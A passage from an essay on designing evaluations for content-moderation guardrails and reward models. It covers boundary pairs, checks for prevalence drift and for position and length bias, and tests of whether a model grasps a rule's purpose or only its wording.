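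Rarity does not always widen a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the result with a larger body of work on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which tests for both effects in novices and experts identifying cancerous blood cells, cites Lyu and colleagues for the finding that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. Moderators whose decisions are regularly reviewed might therefore drift differently from moderators who get no feedback.

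A human baseline should keep the proportions of clear and borderline posts constant across definitions and repeat some borderline posts early and late in each session to measure any drift. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* adapts the dot experiment to 240 written statements, sorted beforehand into healthy, ambiguous and ill. Sorting the forum's posts the same way would let a tester track the ambiguous ones separately. A guardrail that judges each post in a fresh prompt can't drift like this, but one that judges posts in batches might, so the tester should also vary the other posts in each batch.

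### The same design for reward models

A test of a reward model would use kinds of response instead of kinds of harm. Suppose the intended category is "misleading answers". Developers could train the model to give low scores to invented facts and false quotations, then test it on accurate figures that mislead because context is missing. The near misses would be answers that look suspicious but aren't misleading, such as surprising claims that are true.

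Each boundary pair uses the same two responses under two criteria that favour different responses, like the short and long answers about Superman under "be brief" and "be thorough". A model passes only if it ranks the right response higher under both criteria. Only the tests with a fixed standard can fairly assess a conventional reward model.

A pair in which one answer is far better written is harder than a pair of equally good answers, because the criterion has to outweigh the model's general preference. The tester could first measure each model's preference with no criterion, then report the pair score separately for pairs where that preference is weak and pairs where it is strong. A model that reverses only its weak preferences is using the criterion as a tie-breaker.

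Always choosing the first response, or always choosing the longer one, is the equivalent of blocking everything. The tester can detect the first habit by presenting each pair in both orders, and the second by including criteria under which the shorter response should win. The tester should also try a baseline that is given the responses but not the criterion. For the human comparison, a different group of annotators should judge each criterion, so that nobody's first verdict influences their second.

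### Following a text and understanding its purpose

A serious objection to this design is that boundary pairs measure only whether a model follows the written policy. A model that allows satire when the policy exempts it has followed an instruction, but it may not know why the forum prohibits harassment or what the policy's writers would say about a case they forgot. Martin and Roger's results partly support this objection, because general instruction training unrelated to harm was enough to stop most of the sticking.

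Testing on held-out kinds addresses part of the objection if the policy doesn't name them, but cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict provide a more direct test. On the forum, the purpose of the rule "Do not post home addresses" is to protect people from strangers. An online marketplace might have the same rule to stop sellers from arranging deals outside the site and avoiding its fees.

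| Post | Literal reading | Forum's purpose | Marketplace's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller's own home address, for buyers who want to pay in cash | Block | Allow | Block |
| Directions to a stranger's house, with no address | Allow | Block | Allow |

A model that reads the rule literally gets both marketplace cases right and both forum cases wrong. One that ignores the rule and blocks whatever seems dangerous does the reverse. Only a model that uses the rule's purpose gets all four right. The test needs both sites because, on the forum alone, a model with a general sense of harm would give the same answers as one that understands this particular rule.

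The objection also applies if the prompt states the purpose, since the model may just be following that sentence. But a sentence about protecting people from strangers doesn't mention directions to a house, so the model has to work out that they matter. Obeying a text and understanding it then seem to differ in degree, depending on how much the model has to work out. A tester could vary how much that is by stating the purpose, describing only the site, or giving a few past decisions without explanation.

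Some evidence suggests that models learn more than verdicts from examples. Del Pinal and colleagues asked their models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on responses revised under a consequentialist constitution agreed more with utilitarian statements than the original model did, and less with statements about unconditional duties. Training under a duty-based constitution had the opposite effect. The pattern appeared even in models whose only harmful examples concerned harassment or illegal acts. However, the revised responses may have mentioned consequences or duties, so the models could have learned that vocabulary along with, or instead of, a way of deciding cases. The test with the virtue-ethics constitution was less informative because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics.

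The people who wrote the policy, or others who know its purpose, must label cases like the seller's address, and they should settle on their labels before any model is tested. Where they disagree, or never considered the question, the correct label is "unclear", and a model that confidently blocks or allows the post has made a mistake. Some operators will prefer a literal guardrail, since users can predict its verdicts and appeal against them. The test should therefore report the score on these cases separately from the boundary-pair score, so that an operator who wants the wording enforced can disregard it.
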